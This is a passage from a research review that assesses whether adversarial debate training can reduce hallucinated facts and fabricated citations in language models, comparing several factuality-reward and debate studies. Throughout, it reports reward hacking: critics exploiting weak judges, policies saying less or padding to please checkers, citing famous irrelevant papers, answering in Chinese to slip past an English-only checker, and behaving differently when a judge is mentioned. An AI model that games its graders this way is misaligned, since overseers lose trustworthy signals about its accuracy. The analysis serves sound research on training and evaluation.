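Wells and colleagues present their results as early signs that the method can work, not as a comparison of methods. The published curves come from one random seed. They spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the prompts for the unopposed proposer, which could explain some of debate's advantage. The prompts also contained a note about seeking the truth, and the researchers did not test its effect separately. They also did not run a comparison with a fixed critic, so we cannot tell from their results whether training the critic helped.

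### Why the two studies differ

Kenton and colleagues think the other group's problems were too easy. They say Qwen could already solve most of the MATH problems and recognise correct solutions before training, which is probably why the other group handicapped it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Kenton and colleagues' own policy still had to learn both to solve its problems and to criticise solutions. They also point out that their models were more capable and that they updated all of the policy's weights.

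There is good evidence for the first part of this. Wells and colleagues report that the Qwen judge was almost perfect at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start, and that the training methods gave nearly the same accuracy with this judge. A critic can add little when the judge is already that accurate. Some of the rise in accuracy might also reflect the policy learning to fit its reasoning into the limit, which would help explain why even the unopposed proposer improved.

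Easy problems are only part of why the critic overwhelmed the judge, and the debate rules probably mattered too. The DeepMind critic had at most 150 words and never spoke last when there was a rebuttal, while the critic in the other study's longer debates had up to 768 tokens per turn and the closing statement. When the DeepMind team removed the word limit in preliminary runs, their critic also hacked the judge, and Kenton and colleagues add in their blog post that accuracy then collapsed. Both studies therefore suggest that an unrestricted critic tends to exploit a weak judge. They differ in how much this harmed the proposer, and we can't isolate the reason because the models, problems and lengths of training also differed.

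### What debate training costs

A debate requires at least twice as many turns from the policy as a plain answer, and the judge has more to read. The DeepMind runs also took more steps to reach their peak because they needed a lower learning rate and divided each batch between two roles. Kenton and colleagues add that the two roles may interfere with each other when they share weights. Training a separate critic would avoid this but double the memory needed for the weights.

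Wells and colleagues used 512 debates in each training step, eight on each of 64 problems. In the longer form, a debate contained up to six pieces of text, including each side's private reasoning, and totaled about 4,500 tokens. They estimate that, at the prices they paid, a step cost around $2.50 and a run of 100 steps about $250. Testing four set-ups three times each would cost $3,000, and using a larger or newer model could easily multiply that by ten.

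Imitating training by sampling can cost more than training. Arcadia Alignment sampled 50 solutions to a single problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, for a total of about 52,500 debater responses. This cost about $500 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, twice as much as a whole training run with the smaller Qwen model.

### From mathematics to citations

The most useful result for hallucination is that an opponent can keep a judge's verdicts informative for longer. But neither study measured factual recall or citations. Both scored the final answer, so a solution that reached the right number through false statements counted as a success.

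The DeepMind judge's prompt warned that the proposer might cite results that do not exist, and told the judge to reject any solution that relied on an advanced theorem or a paper without proving the result in full. This rule is sensible in mathematics, where a proof can replace a reference, but it gives the proposer no reason to check whether a theorem is real, because the judge should reject an unproved theorem either way. Applied to a medical question, the same rule would teach a model to leave out its sources, since reasoning alone cannot prove what happened in a clinical trial.

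When the mathematics judge doubted both debaters, it could also work through a solution itself. A judge without a search tool cannot check a disputed reference this way and must rely on its memory. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be harder to detect outside mathematics, and they name extending their method to tasks without checkable answers as its most important open question.

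## Training experiments that measure hallucination directly

Four studies trained language models and then measured how closely their answers agreed with documents or bibliographic records, which the mathematics experiments did not do. None of the four used adversarial debate. In the first, a single model cross-checks its own answers in several roles. The other three reward factuality directly, using an automatic checker that compares answers with sources. These methods need no opponent, so debate training would have to outperform them to justify adding one.

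### A model that answers its own claims again

*MARCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at Alibaba for answering questions from supplied documents. One model plays three roles under different prompts. The Solver reads the question and the documents and writes a response. The Proposer turns the claims in that response into questions and notes the response's answer to each. A checker then answers the same questions from the documents, without seeing the response or the noted answers. Li and colleagues hide the response because, they argue, a checker that reads a fluent response alongside the documents tends to approve it.

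If *aᵢ* is the response's answer to question *i* and *âᵢ* is the checker's, the reward is

*R* = 0 if *aᵢ* = *âᵢ* for every *i*, and −1 otherwise.

Suppose the documents describe a trial in which 240 patients took 5 milligrams of a drug daily for 12 weeks, but the response gives the dose as 50 milligrams. The question writer produces three questions, whose answers in the response are 240, 50 and 12. The checker answers the same questions from the documents several times, and its majority answers are 240, 5 and 12. The doses don't match, so the whole response earns −1, even though the other two numbers are right. A response with the correct dose would earn 0, the highest possible reward.

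The training algorithm, PPO, compares each reward with a predicted reward. If the prediction for this question were −0.6, the wrong response would score 0.4 below it and become less likely, while a correct response would score 0.6 above it and become more likely. Li and colleagues apply the same reward to the checker's text, so training also changes how the model looks up answers.

The proposer and checker in MARCH cooperate for a shared reward, which is highest when their answers match. A checker that exposes an error is penalised along with the proposer, whereas a critic in an adversarial debate would gain from exposing it. MARCH is therefore structured cross-checking rather than adversarial debate, and its results cannot show whether an opponent would help.

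### Results before and after MARCH training

Li and colleagues trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model with eight billion parameters. They trained one on 4,721 biomedical questions and the other on 9,000 general questions that require facts from several documents. Many of the supplied documents were irrelevant, including 88% of those in one of the general sets. The training used no correct answers or human labels.

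The researchers then tested the models on three sets of tasks with source documents. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, judged whether each response was consistent with its sources. The table gives the percentage of responses it judged consistent.

| Test | Before training | Biomedical training | General training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, summaries | 71.3 | 86.7 | 92.7 |
| RAGTruth, prose from structured data | 48.7 | 72.7 | 72.0 |
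| RAGTruth, question answering | 63.3 | 83.5 | 83.5 |
| FaithBench | 37.5 | 56.9 | 52.8 |
| FACTS Grounding | 57.1 | 85.2 | 80.1 |

Averaged over the first four rows, the share of failed responses fell from 44.8% to about 25%. This large improvement is probably an overestimate, because the researchers saved a version of the model every 20 steps and reported the one with the highest average on these same tests. Some figures also conflict. The untrained model scores 48.7% on structured data in the main results but 28.7% in the ablations, which change one part of the method at a time. The 80.1% on FACTS Grounding matches an ablation run that trained only the proposer, while the run that trained both roles scored 76.6%.

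The ablations also compared the all-or-nothing reward with a proportional one, which subtracts only the share of claims that fail. These are the results after general training, averaged from the scores on the individual tests:

| Text that the reward trains | Reward | RAGTruth and FACTS Grounding | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 55.1 | 19.3 |
| Proposer's | Proportional | 69.0 | 29.1 |
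| Proposer's | All or nothing | 79.6 | 31.6 |
| Proposer's and checker's | Proportional | 75.8 | 28.3 |
| Proposer's and checker's | All or nothing | 78.8 | 37.8 |

The all-or-nothing reward did better in both pairs. With that reward, training the checker's text as well improved question answering but not the hallucination tests. With the proportional reward, it raised the hallucination average from 69.0 to 75.8, while question answering fell slightly. After biomedical training with the all-or-nothing reward, it improved both, raising the hallucination average from 72.4 to 76.6. No ablation used a checker that could read the response, so the experiment does not show how much the blinding contributes.

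Changing the reward from 0 and −1 to 1 and 0 lowered the biomedical model's average on the hallucination tests from 76.6 to 69.5. Li and colleagues think the penalty corrects errors more forcefully. But the two scales differ only by a constant, so the choice should matter little once the algorithm predicts rewards accurately. The gap may instead come from poor predictions early in training or from variation between runs.

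The question-answering column shows average accuracy on three sets of questions that require facts from several documents. Two of these sets also supplied the general training questions, but biomedical training raised the average almost as much, from 19.3% to 35.7%. Ordinary preference training, with an existing reward model that was not designed for factual accuracy, did better still, at 44.7%. Adding MARCH to preference training raised the average to 49.6%. MARCH also improved the accuracy of a stronger starting model, Qwen3-8B, on these questions, but only from 67.3% to about 72%.

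### What the MARCH reward misses

In the version Li and colleagues trained, the questions cover only numbers. The prompt specifies one question about each critical number in the response, with a bare number as the answer. In the drug example, a response could claim that the drug prevented fractures when the trial had found no effect, and still earn the full reward by getting the numbers for patients, dose and duration right.

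In one of the paper's worked cases, the proposer described a form of parkinsonism found on Guadeloupe, including its resistance to a standard drug, its appearance on brain scans and its link to a tropical fruit. The question writer produced five questions, all about percentages. The checker matched all five, which satisfies the condition for full reward, but nothing tested the other claims.

Two of the five questions were about patients' hallucinations, in the medical sense. The response gave a range of 52% to 59%. According to the checker's evidence, 52% came from one group of patients and 59% from another. The checker could not see the response, but the questions repeated its framing by asking for the lower and upper ends of the range. The checker therefore found a number for each end and did not check whether the range was a fair summary.

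A response can also get a higher reward by containing fewer numbers. If each number has a 90% chance of matching, a response with five numbers passes 59% of the time (0.9⁵) and one with two passes 81%. Under the formula as written, a response with no numbers always passes. Li and colleagues anticipated this and found that the average number of questions fell during training, most steeply when training also covered the checker's text. Telling the question writer to produce at least three questions slowed the decline.

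That instruction does not make the response more informative, because the question writer can fill its quota with trivial numbers. The researchers also do not report how long the responses to the hallucination tests were, or how many correct claims they contained. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the model saying less. The improvement in question answering suggests that this isn't the whole explanation, since a model cannot answer more questions correctly just by saying less.

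The third weakness comes from using one model for every role. If the model tends to confuse two similar numbers in a document, the proposer and the checker can make the same mistake, and their answers will match. A majority vote removes occasional errors but not a consistent misreading. In the condition for when checking is worthwhile, *d* is here the chance that a false claim produces a mismatch, and *f* is the chance that a true claim does. Suppose the checker repeats 40% of the proposer's errors and misreads 10% of the numbers that the proposer got right. Then *d* is 0.6, *f* is 0.1, and *d* − *f* is only 0.5. Training the two roles to agree could reduce *d* further, because they receive the full reward even when they share an error.

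### Rewarding answers with no contradictions

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used a separate model to check answers. They collected up to ten web pages in advance for each training question. When the model being trained answered, a search program picked the most relevant passages from those pages, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, checked whether the answer contradicted them. The reward, which they call a binary retrieval-augmented reward, was 1 if the checker found no contradictions and 0 if it found any.

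The researchers trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, on questions people had asked chatbots. To measure hallucination in long answers, they had different models split each answer into claims and check them against documents. For short answers, they measured the share of questions the model got wrong when it was allowed to answer "I don't know". The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, along with its scores on AlpacaEval, a test in which a model judges the general quality of responses.

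| Training | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Imitation of its most factual answers | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 |
| DPO, preferring more factual answers | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| Reward from a judge of overall quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| Reward for the share of claims supported | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

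The binary reward reduced hallucination most, with little loss of general quality. The researchers stopped training whenever any general benchmark fell by more than 10%, which also helped limit the losses.

Training on the quality judge's scores, which is ordinary RLAIF, increased the share of false claims in long answers. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 10, because the judge gave more weight to detail. A debate judge that decides which answer is better overall might have the same fault, so its instructions would need to make factual errors decisive.

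Rewarding the share of supported claims lowered the false-claim rate almost as much as the binary reward did, but the policy learned to add irrelevant truths and to replace details with safe generalities. Wang and colleagues' fact-authenticity score has the same padding problem. Padding does not help under the binary reward because a true sentence cannot make up for a false one.

The binary reward instead favours leaving things out. Biographies written by Qwen3-8B shrank from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, almost entirely because false claims fell from 21.2 to 5.0. The number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. When the researchers weakened the penalty for drifting from the original model, the trained model gave very short, uninformative answers, which seldom contradict anything.

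This penalty is important because "I don't know" also earns 1, so the reward alone never favours guessing over abstaining. This reverses the exam-style scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticise, but it gives the model no reason to answer at all. The penalty supplies one. For a reward *r* and a penalty of strength β, the ideal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(*y* | *x*) e^(*r*/β),

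where π₀ is the original model. Since β was 0.001 for Qwen3-8B, wrong answers would almost disappear, while correct answers and abstentions would keep their original proportions to each other. Suppose the original model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, wrongly 38% of the time and abstains 2% of the time. The ideal policy would answer correctly about 97% of the time. If the original figures were 1%, 95% and 4%, it would abstain 80% of the time.

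Actual training stops well short of this ideal, and the model must also identify doubtful questions it has not seen before, but the results show the same pattern. On PopQA, a test of facts about often obscure subjects, the trained model abstained on 55.2% of the questions. Among those it answered, accuracy rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. It lost a few correct answers by abstaining. When the researchers required it to answer every question, it was as accurate as before, so training had not removed the knowledge but had made the model more selective about using it.

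The checker looks only for contradictions, so it accepts a false claim that no retrieved passage addresses. The invented 2002 article on homocysteine could pass, because web pages rarely mention that a particular article does not exist. Chen and colleagues did not count fabricated references, so their results don't show whether the method reduces them.

### Rewarding references that exist

A Stanford course project targeted fabricated references directly. Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to answer medical questions with references from memory. A program looked up each reference in two bibliographic databases, CrossRef and OpenAlex, and accepted it if the title, authors, journal and year matched a record closely enough. The reward was

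*R* = (*N*ᵥ − 2*N*ᵢ)/*N* − 0.1*k*/*S*,

where *N* is the number of references, *N*ᵥ the number accepted, *N*ᵢ the number rejected, *S* the number of sentences and *k* the number of sentences without a citation. An answer with no references scored −1.

For example, if two of eight references are real, the first term is (2 − 12)/8 = −1.25. If two of the ten sentences lack a citation, the second term subtracts 0.02, so the reward is −1.27.

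Goyal trained the model with GRPO on questions about COVID-19, then had it answer 40 other medical questions four times each. The share of references that the program rejected fell from 85.5% to 76.7% after 750 training steps, then rose to 79.7% by step 1,479. A smaller model also did best at step 750, although it got worse afterward by amounts small enough to be chance. Goyal used the same 40 questions to choose the best step and to measure the improvement, and ran the training with only one random seed.

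The trained model gave more real references across the 160 answers, 287 compared with 168. It also gave slightly more references overall, so the number rejected fell only from about 990 to 945. It still averaged about six unverifiable references per answer. An untrained Llama model with 70 billion parameters did better, with 68.5% of its references rejected.

The score of −1 for citing nothing was meant to stop the model from avoiding the test, but the penalty was too small to do so reliably. If every sentence has a citation and a share *v* of the references is real, the reward is 3*v* − 2, so citing scores higher than not citing only if *v* is above one third. The model's share was 14.5% before training and 23.3% at its best, when its average reward was −1.31. It would have scored higher by citing nothing. It did not learn to do so, perhaps because it rarely or never tried answering without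 references, but it might with a different prompt or longer training.

The reward also changed which papers the model cited. Mentions of the *New England Journal of Medicine* rose from 68 to 89, as the model turned to well-known papers that it could recall. On a question about how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the untrained model cited a study on that subject, while the trained model cited better-known research on cannabidiol for anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia. Goyal attributes this to a reward for citing papers that exist, whether or not they are relevant.

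The share of references with a DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication, also fell from 54% to 14%, so fewer references gave readers the quickest way to find the source. Goyal interprets this as the model learning not to invent DOIs. The drop could also account for some of the improvement, because the program can reject a real paper with the wrong DOI but accept it with no DOI.

### When a checker fails as a reward

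An entailment classifier takes a claim and some evidence and classifies the evidence as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither, which a database lookup cannot do. *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) found that such a checker's accuracy on a standard test, which developers usually use to choose one, did not predict how useful it was in training.

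In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B was trained to search medical texts and answer patients' questions. The main part of the reward compared the answer with a reference answer. This part was then multiplied by 1 + φ, where φ is the average score a checker gave the answer's claims. A supported claim scores +1, a contradicted one −1.5 and a neutral one 0, each multiplied by the checker's confidence.

One of the checkers was Meditron-3-8B, a medical language model that had reached 81.2% accuracy on entailment in earlier work after further training. In these runs, the researchers took its verdicts from the probabilities it assigned to each label. It labelled at least 97% of the claims neutral. At a rate of 97%, if verdicts were independent, about 86% of answers with five claims would have only neutral verdicts (0.97⁵). For those answers, φ would be zero whatever they contained, leaving the policy almost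 nothing to learn from the checker.

The problem was partly that the system had cut the evidence to 256 tokens, which often left only a sentence or two of each passage. Allowing 768 tokens raised the share of supported claims from 0% to 35.7%. A second checker, a small classifier trained on medical entailment, gave varied verdicts from the start. Only this checker gave a usable signal, although its test accuracy of 84.1% was similar to the first one's.

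The earlier formula *d* − *f* = 2*a* − 1, which converts a judge's accuracy into an incentive, also assumes that the test claims resemble those the policy writes. If a checker labels every claim neutral during training, *d* equals *f*, whatever the checker scored beforehand.

A stronger checker, GPT-4o-mini, caused the opposite problem. Answers with fewer claims had fewer contradictions, so the policy's answers shrank from an average of 394 characters to 130. After the researchers penalised very short answers, the policy stopped searching in 98% of cases and relied on memory. They added a bonus for searching, but the policy later began answering in Chinese, which the checker's English-only prompt could not handle properly. The researchers stopped this by instructing the policy to answer in English.

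Ji and colleagues conclude that a moderate signal produces better answers than a strong one, but their evidence is weak. They measured quality by similarity to answers written by physicians. Training with the small classifier produced a score of 0.600 and training with GPT-4o-mini produced 0.591, each in a single run, and the researchers accept that the difference could be noise. Training with the nearly useless Meditron checker produced 0.599, compared with 0.538 for the untrained model. Most of the improvement therefore came from parts of the training other than the checker, such as the comparison with reference answers and the pressure to use the required format.

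### What an opponent could add

Debate adds little when a program can settle the question. A database lookup can show that a reference is missing with less computation than two models need to argue about it. Chen and colleagues' checker, which used no critic, removed about three quarters of the false claims from biographies.

A critic could be more useful for errors these checkers cannot recognise. In the cannabidiol answer, it could point out that a cited paper concerns epilepsy, and a judge could confirm this from the abstract. In the Guadeloupe case, it could object that the range combined two groups of patients. Unlike the MARCH checker, the critic would gain by disagreeing with the proposer.

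A critic could also object to omissions, which a search for contradictions cannot detect. This would help only if the judge penalises serious omissions. If the judge penalises only false statements, a critic that searches hard for them gives the proposer even more reason to say little.

The judge would still have to give verdicts that distinguish good answers from bad ones. In the mathematics study by Wells and colleagues, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions, which weakened the signal much as constant neutral verdicts do. To detect this problem where no reliable checker exists, developers would need experts to label samples of answers during training.

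Researchers could test the method first on citations. They could train on debate verdicts alone, withholding the bibliographic databases from the reward much as Kenton and colleagues withheld the answers to their mathematics problems, and then use the databases to count fabricated references. The baseline would use the same judge without a critic, and a second comparison would use a direct reward like Goyal's, with full access to the records. The critic and judge would still need some access to sources, such as a search tool that returns abstracts. The researchers would also have to count the relevant references and correct claims in each answer, because a model can fabricate less by citing famous but irrelevant papers or by citing nothing.

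## Whether the training carries over beyond debate

Developers who train a model through debate want better answers from it when no debate is taking place. A user who asks how homocysteine affects bone gets one reply, with no critic to attack it and no judge to score it. For the training to reduce hallucination in that reply, an improvement has to carry over in four ways:

- from the debate to the answer that the model writes alone
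- from the training questions to new questions of the same kind
- from the training subject to other subjects, such as from mathematics to medicine
- from debating to ordinary factual writing with citations

Researchers have tested the first three, mostly on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Most of their methods use deliberative debate, and one uses games with no debate. None of these experiments measured hallucination.

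### From the debate to the unaided answer

In their mathematics experiment, Kenton and colleagues scored the proposer's first solution, which it writes before any critique. Their two-point gain over a judge without a critic is therefore a gain in unaided answers. Other methods let a model read its peers' answers before it gives its final one. A model trained this way could get better at discussion without getting better at answering alone.

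In *Debate, Train, Evolve*, Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025) trained single models to give the answer that a group would have agreed on. Three agents answer a question separately. Each then looks for errors in its own reasoning, criticises the other two agents' answers and revises its own answer. It may change its answer only if it adds a reasoning step that no agent has used. The debate ends when all three agree, or when a fixed number of rounds has passed and a majority vote decides the answer.

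The agreed answer, *y**, takes the place of an answer key, so the method needs no correct answers. The policy answers the same question alone, and its reward is

2[*y* = *y**] + ½*F* + ½e^(−*L*/120).

The first bracket is 1 if the policy's answer matches the group's and 0 otherwise, *F* is a score for following the required format, and *L* is the length of the response in tokens. For a correctly formatted response of 120 tokens, matching the group raises the reward from 0.68 to 2.68. This is deliberative debate, because no agent gains by defeating another. Agents receive the full reward even when the whole group makes the same error.

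The researchers trained six open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. On GSM-Plus, which contains school mathematics problems altered to make them harder, the models' accuracy when answering alone rose by an average of 8.92 points. The trained models, still answering alone, also beat debates among three untrained agents by an average of 2.38 points. Llama 3.1 8B scored 55.6% alone and 60.8% in a three-agent debate before training, and 66.2% alone afterwards.

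It is less clear that the discussion itself produced the gain. When Srivastava and colleagues trained only on questions that had led to at least one round of critique, three of the models scored an average of 4.43 points lower than when trained on every question. The full set also included questions on which all the agents had agreed immediately, but it was larger, which could explain the difference. A model trained to match a plain majority vote, with no critiques, would be a useful comparison.

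*Learning from Self-Debate* compares debate training with ordinary reinforcement learning more directly. An answer earns +1 if it matches the known answer and −1 otherwise. The model first writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem. In the more successful version of the method, the researchers then pick one solution with the most common answer and one with the second most common, and show both to the model as a disagreement between two agents. The model weighs them and writes a new answer. Training updates the model on both the original solutions and the new answers.

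The table compares this method with the same reinforcement learning algorithm without the debate training. The figures are average accuracy on four mathematics tests.

| Model | Five agents after one round of debate | One agent alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.6% → 35.8% | 30.8% → 32.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 52.9% → 57.7% | 51.1% → 52.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.6% → 61.6% | 52.7% → 56.3% |

All three models improved when answering alone, but by less than in debate. Some of the unaided gain may come from extra training, since the debate examples add more updates. To test this, the researchers cut the 4-billion-parameter model's training from 200 steps to 125, so it used less computing than the ordinary run. After a debate, it was still more accurate than the baseline, at 55.8% compared with 52.9%. But a majority vote of five unaided answers was right 51.8% of the time, compared with 52.8%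 for the baseline.

The paper's theory suggests why the benefit appears mainly in debate. It follows an agent's probability *p* of giving the correct answer from one round to the next. If the agent's peers are as accurate as it is, reading their answers leaves *p* unchanged on average. The probability rises only when the agent's own critique of what it has read favours the correct answer:

expected new *p* = old *p* + *δ*/(*S* + *C*).

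Here *δ* measures how much the critique favours the correct answer, *S* is the weight of the agent's existing belief, and *C* is the weight of the new evidence. Debate training is meant to raise *δ*, but an agent answering alone has no peers' answers to criticise.

The evidence from Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MADA-RL*, is harder to interpret. They trained six small add-ons to a 1.5-billion-parameter model, three to act as proposers and three as critics. The proposers learned to solve mathematics problems alone. The critics learned to read all three proposers' answers and write a better one, again with rewards based on known answers. Apart from a small adjustment for length, a critic's advantage was

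2(*R* − *g*),

where *R* is 1 if the critic's answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and *g* is the share of proposers that were correct. If one of the three proposers was correct, a correct critic scores 1.33 and a wrong one −0.67. If all three were correct, a correct critic scores 0 and a wrong one −2. This is meant to reward critics for correcting errors instead of copying the majority. However, *g* does not depend on the critic's answer, so it acts as a baseline and mainly changes how noisy the updates are. Replacing this advantage with the standard one lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, which could be chance.

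With three proposers followed by three critics, average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 39.9% before training to 41.9% after it. The trained proposers scored 36.7% alone, compared with 36.1% for the original model. The proposers never trained on debates, so this small rise doesn't show whether debate training improves answers given alone. To test that, Pulici and colleagues would have to give the trained critics a question with no other answers to read.

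### From training questions to new ones of the same kind

Kenton and colleagues tested their models on problems withheld from training, so their gain in accuracy also extends to new problems. The gap between training and validation reward was smaller under a judge than under RLVR, but this is partly because tricks that fool a judge work on new problems as well.

Srivastava and colleagues trained six models on GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems, and all six improved on GSM-Plus, a set of similar problems, by between 1.0 and 9.2 points. The paper gives the average gain as 5.8 points, but the six published gains average 5.1. Its abstract describes the 5.8 points as the average gain on "all other benchmarks", which makes the result look like evidence of much wider transfer.

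The larger gain of 8.92 points is weaker evidence for this step, because the test questions may have been in the training data. The researchers trained on a pool of 10,552 GSM-Plus questions, as many as the whole set contains. The training did not use correct answers, so the models could not have memorised them, but they could have learned the group's answers to the test questions.

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) compared two goals for debaters, persuading the judge and helping it find the truth. The researchers improved the debaters' prompts and left the models' weights unchanged. They began with 35 prompts in seven styles, including rationality, authority and emotional appeal. Models using these prompts debated questions from QuALITY, again before a judge that could not see the passage. In each of 20 generations, the researchers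 discarded the lower-rated half of the prompts in nearly every style, and a language model wrote variations on the rest.

In the persuasion condition, a prompt's rating rose when it won debates, whichever answer it had defended. In the truth condition, the researchers rated prompts in pairs, by whether the judge chose the correct answer. The gap between training and test accuracy was up to 13.94% smaller for prompts selected for persuasion than for those selected for truth, and their test accuracy was as high or higher.

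Reedi and colleagues conclude that competition produces reasoning skills that transfer better, but how they selected prompts could also explain the smaller gap between training and test accuracy. Some training sets had as few as three questions. Choosing the prompts with the highest accuracy on three questions will pick some that were lucky, and their accuracy will fall on new questions. Choosing the most persuasive prompts selects less directly for this luck, so their training accuracy is likely to be less inflated.

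They also report a correlation of 0.89 between a prompt's persuasion rating and the judge's accuracy on new questions. The correlation includes a style called "Inept", for which they deliberately kept the worst prompts. Very bad debaters lose debates and also tell the judge little, so including them would raise the correlation even if the good prompts showed no such pattern. The experiment also measured only the judge's accuracy during debates, so it did not test whether the prompts would improve answers written without a debate.

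### From one subject to another

Gains were smaller on subjects the models weren't trained on. After training on GSM8K, Srivastava and colleagues' models improved by an average of 1.7 points on an easy set of school science questions, 2.5 points on a harder set and 1.7 points on common-sense questions. Results varied widely between models. On the harder science questions, Llama 3.1 8B gained 6.7 points, while the smaller Llama 3.2 3B lost 1.1. Qwen 1.5B lost 2.2 points on the common-sense questions.

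*Learning from Self-Debate* also tests its mathematics-trained models on other subjects. The majority vote of their unaided answers averaged 73.6% on four tests, compared with 71.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Most of that gain comes from one test, in which the model predicts which of two chatbot replies people preferred, where accuracy rose from 43.7% to 49.5%. On professional medicine, the test closest to factual knowledge, accuracy fell from 81.9% to 81.4%, though a version that paired solutions at random reached 83.2%. These differences are small and in opposite directions, so they are weak evidence that practice with mathematical disagreements improves medical answers.

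The largest gains across subjects come from an experiment with no debate. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models by self-play on three games: noughts and crosses, a very simple form of poker, and a short negotiation game. The rules determine who wins, so there is no judge to deceive. The table shows each model's average on eight reasoning tests and its score on one of them, MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects.

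| Model | Average of eight tests | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% → 44.5% | 47.2% → 58.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% → 49.6% | 55.7% → 61.1% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% → 33.8% | 30.8% → 49.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% → 25.9% | 49.1% → 50.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% → 61.8% | 57.1% → 58.9% |

Simple games contain no facts about law or biology, so the models must have used what they already knew more effectively or become better at presenting answers in the form the tests required. The second explanation is especially plausible for the first three models, which are base models not yet trained to follow instructions. They gained between 8.0 and 10.5 points on average, while the two post-trained models gained 2.0 and 1.4. Training the smallest model to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model, with no reinforcement learning, also raised its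 score from 34.0% to 39.7%.

Playing against an opponent that kept improving seemed to matter. When Liu and colleagues trained a model against a fixed version of Gemini instead of itself, its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but it gained less on the reasoning tests. They conclude that it learned to exploit Gemini's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues likewise found that a frozen critic did not help.

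The game training could also damage reasoning on other tasks. When the reward was the raw game result, with no baseline subtracted, the model eventually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its general reasoning accuracy fell from 44% to 40%. Subtracting a separate baseline for each role prevented this.

In a post on the forum LessWrong about how models might resist training, Brown, Kirch and colleagues report that they taught a model to answer wrongly on every subject, then trained it through adversarial debates on questions outside health. Its accuracy on health questions recovered almost as well. The model was recovering an ability it already had, so the result does not show that a newly learned skill would carry over in the same way.

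### From debating to factual writing with citations

A preliminary search found no study that trained a model through adversarial debate and then measured its hallucinations outside debate. Such a study could measure them with SimpleQA, long factual answers or an audit of the model's citations. MARCH improved both faithfulness to sources and accuracy on questions that draw on several documents, but its roles cooperate rather than compete. Goyal's model fabricated somewhat fewer references on medical topics outside its training, but its reward came from bibliographic databases rather than debate.

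*Learning from Self-Debate* contains the closest test of a debate-trained model's ordinary writing. The researchers had the mathematics-trained models summarise news articles and scored the summaries with ROUGE, which counts words and phrases shared with a summary written by a person. Debate training had almost no effect on the scores. The single-word score, for example, was 36.0 with debate training and 35.8 without it.

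Further discussion lowered the summaries' ROUGE scores. The debate-trained model's score fell to 34.7 after one round and 32.9 after two, and the baseline's fell by similar amounts. But ROUGE is a poor measure of hallucination because it is based on word overlap. A summary that names the wrong hospital may lose only a word or two of overlap, and an accurate one can score badly for using different words. The researchers suggest that open-ended writing may need debate training on similar tasks.

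Gains in reasoning are not a substitute for this missing test, mainly because reasoning cannot supply a paper's authors and year if the model does not remember them. A mathematics problem usually contains everything needed to solve it, so a model can work out the answer by reasoning more carefully. When it is asked for a reference it does not remember, it has to search or admit that it does not know, and none of the methods that use known or agreed answers rewards it for doing either.

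Some debate rewards also encourage guessing, like the exam-style scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticise. In *Learning from Self-Debate*, answering "I don't know" earns −1, the same as a wrong answer. The consensus reward used by Srivastava and colleagues also encourages guessing, unless the group agrees to abstain.

Accuracy can therefore rise while hallucination gets worse. Suppose that, out of 100 factual questions, a model gets 60 right and 20 wrong and declines to answer the other 20. After training, it answers all 100 and gets 68 right and 32 wrong. Its accuracy has risen by eight percentage points, but it now makes 60% more false statements.

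The format of the tests hides other errors. A multiple-choice question includes the true answer, so the model only has to recognise it. In a literature review, the model decides which claims to make, how many to make and which sources to cite for them. A score based only on the final answer doesn't measure any of those decisions.

### A general habit or a response to the debate format

The best argument for transfer is that checking claims is useful almost everywhere. A policy that learns to verify half-remembered claims before stating them would win debates about medicine, history or law, and this one habit may be easier to learn than a separate rule for each subject. In Kenton and colleagues' design, the proposer's first answer also closely resembles a reply to a user.

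The game experiment gives this argument some support. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to classify the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 solutions to mathematics problems. Late in training, the models worked through separate cases in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. They calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions, presumably because fewer mathematics problems call for it. The models seem to have carried over ways of reasoning that were also useful in mathematics.

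Training with direct factuality rewards is a better precedent for reducing hallucination. Chen and colleagues' model learned to abstain more often on questions about obscure subjects that were not part of its training. Caution about facts can therefore carry over to new questions, at least when an accurate checker supplies the reward.

The training may not carry over beyond debate, because reinforcement learning favours whatever wins under the training conditions. If the training prompts mention a critic and a judge, a policy can learn to check its references when they are mentioned and cite from memory otherwise. The reward doesn't penalise this, because every training example includes a debate. The policy could also learn a writing style that the judge favours, which would carry over to ordinary replies without making them more accurate.

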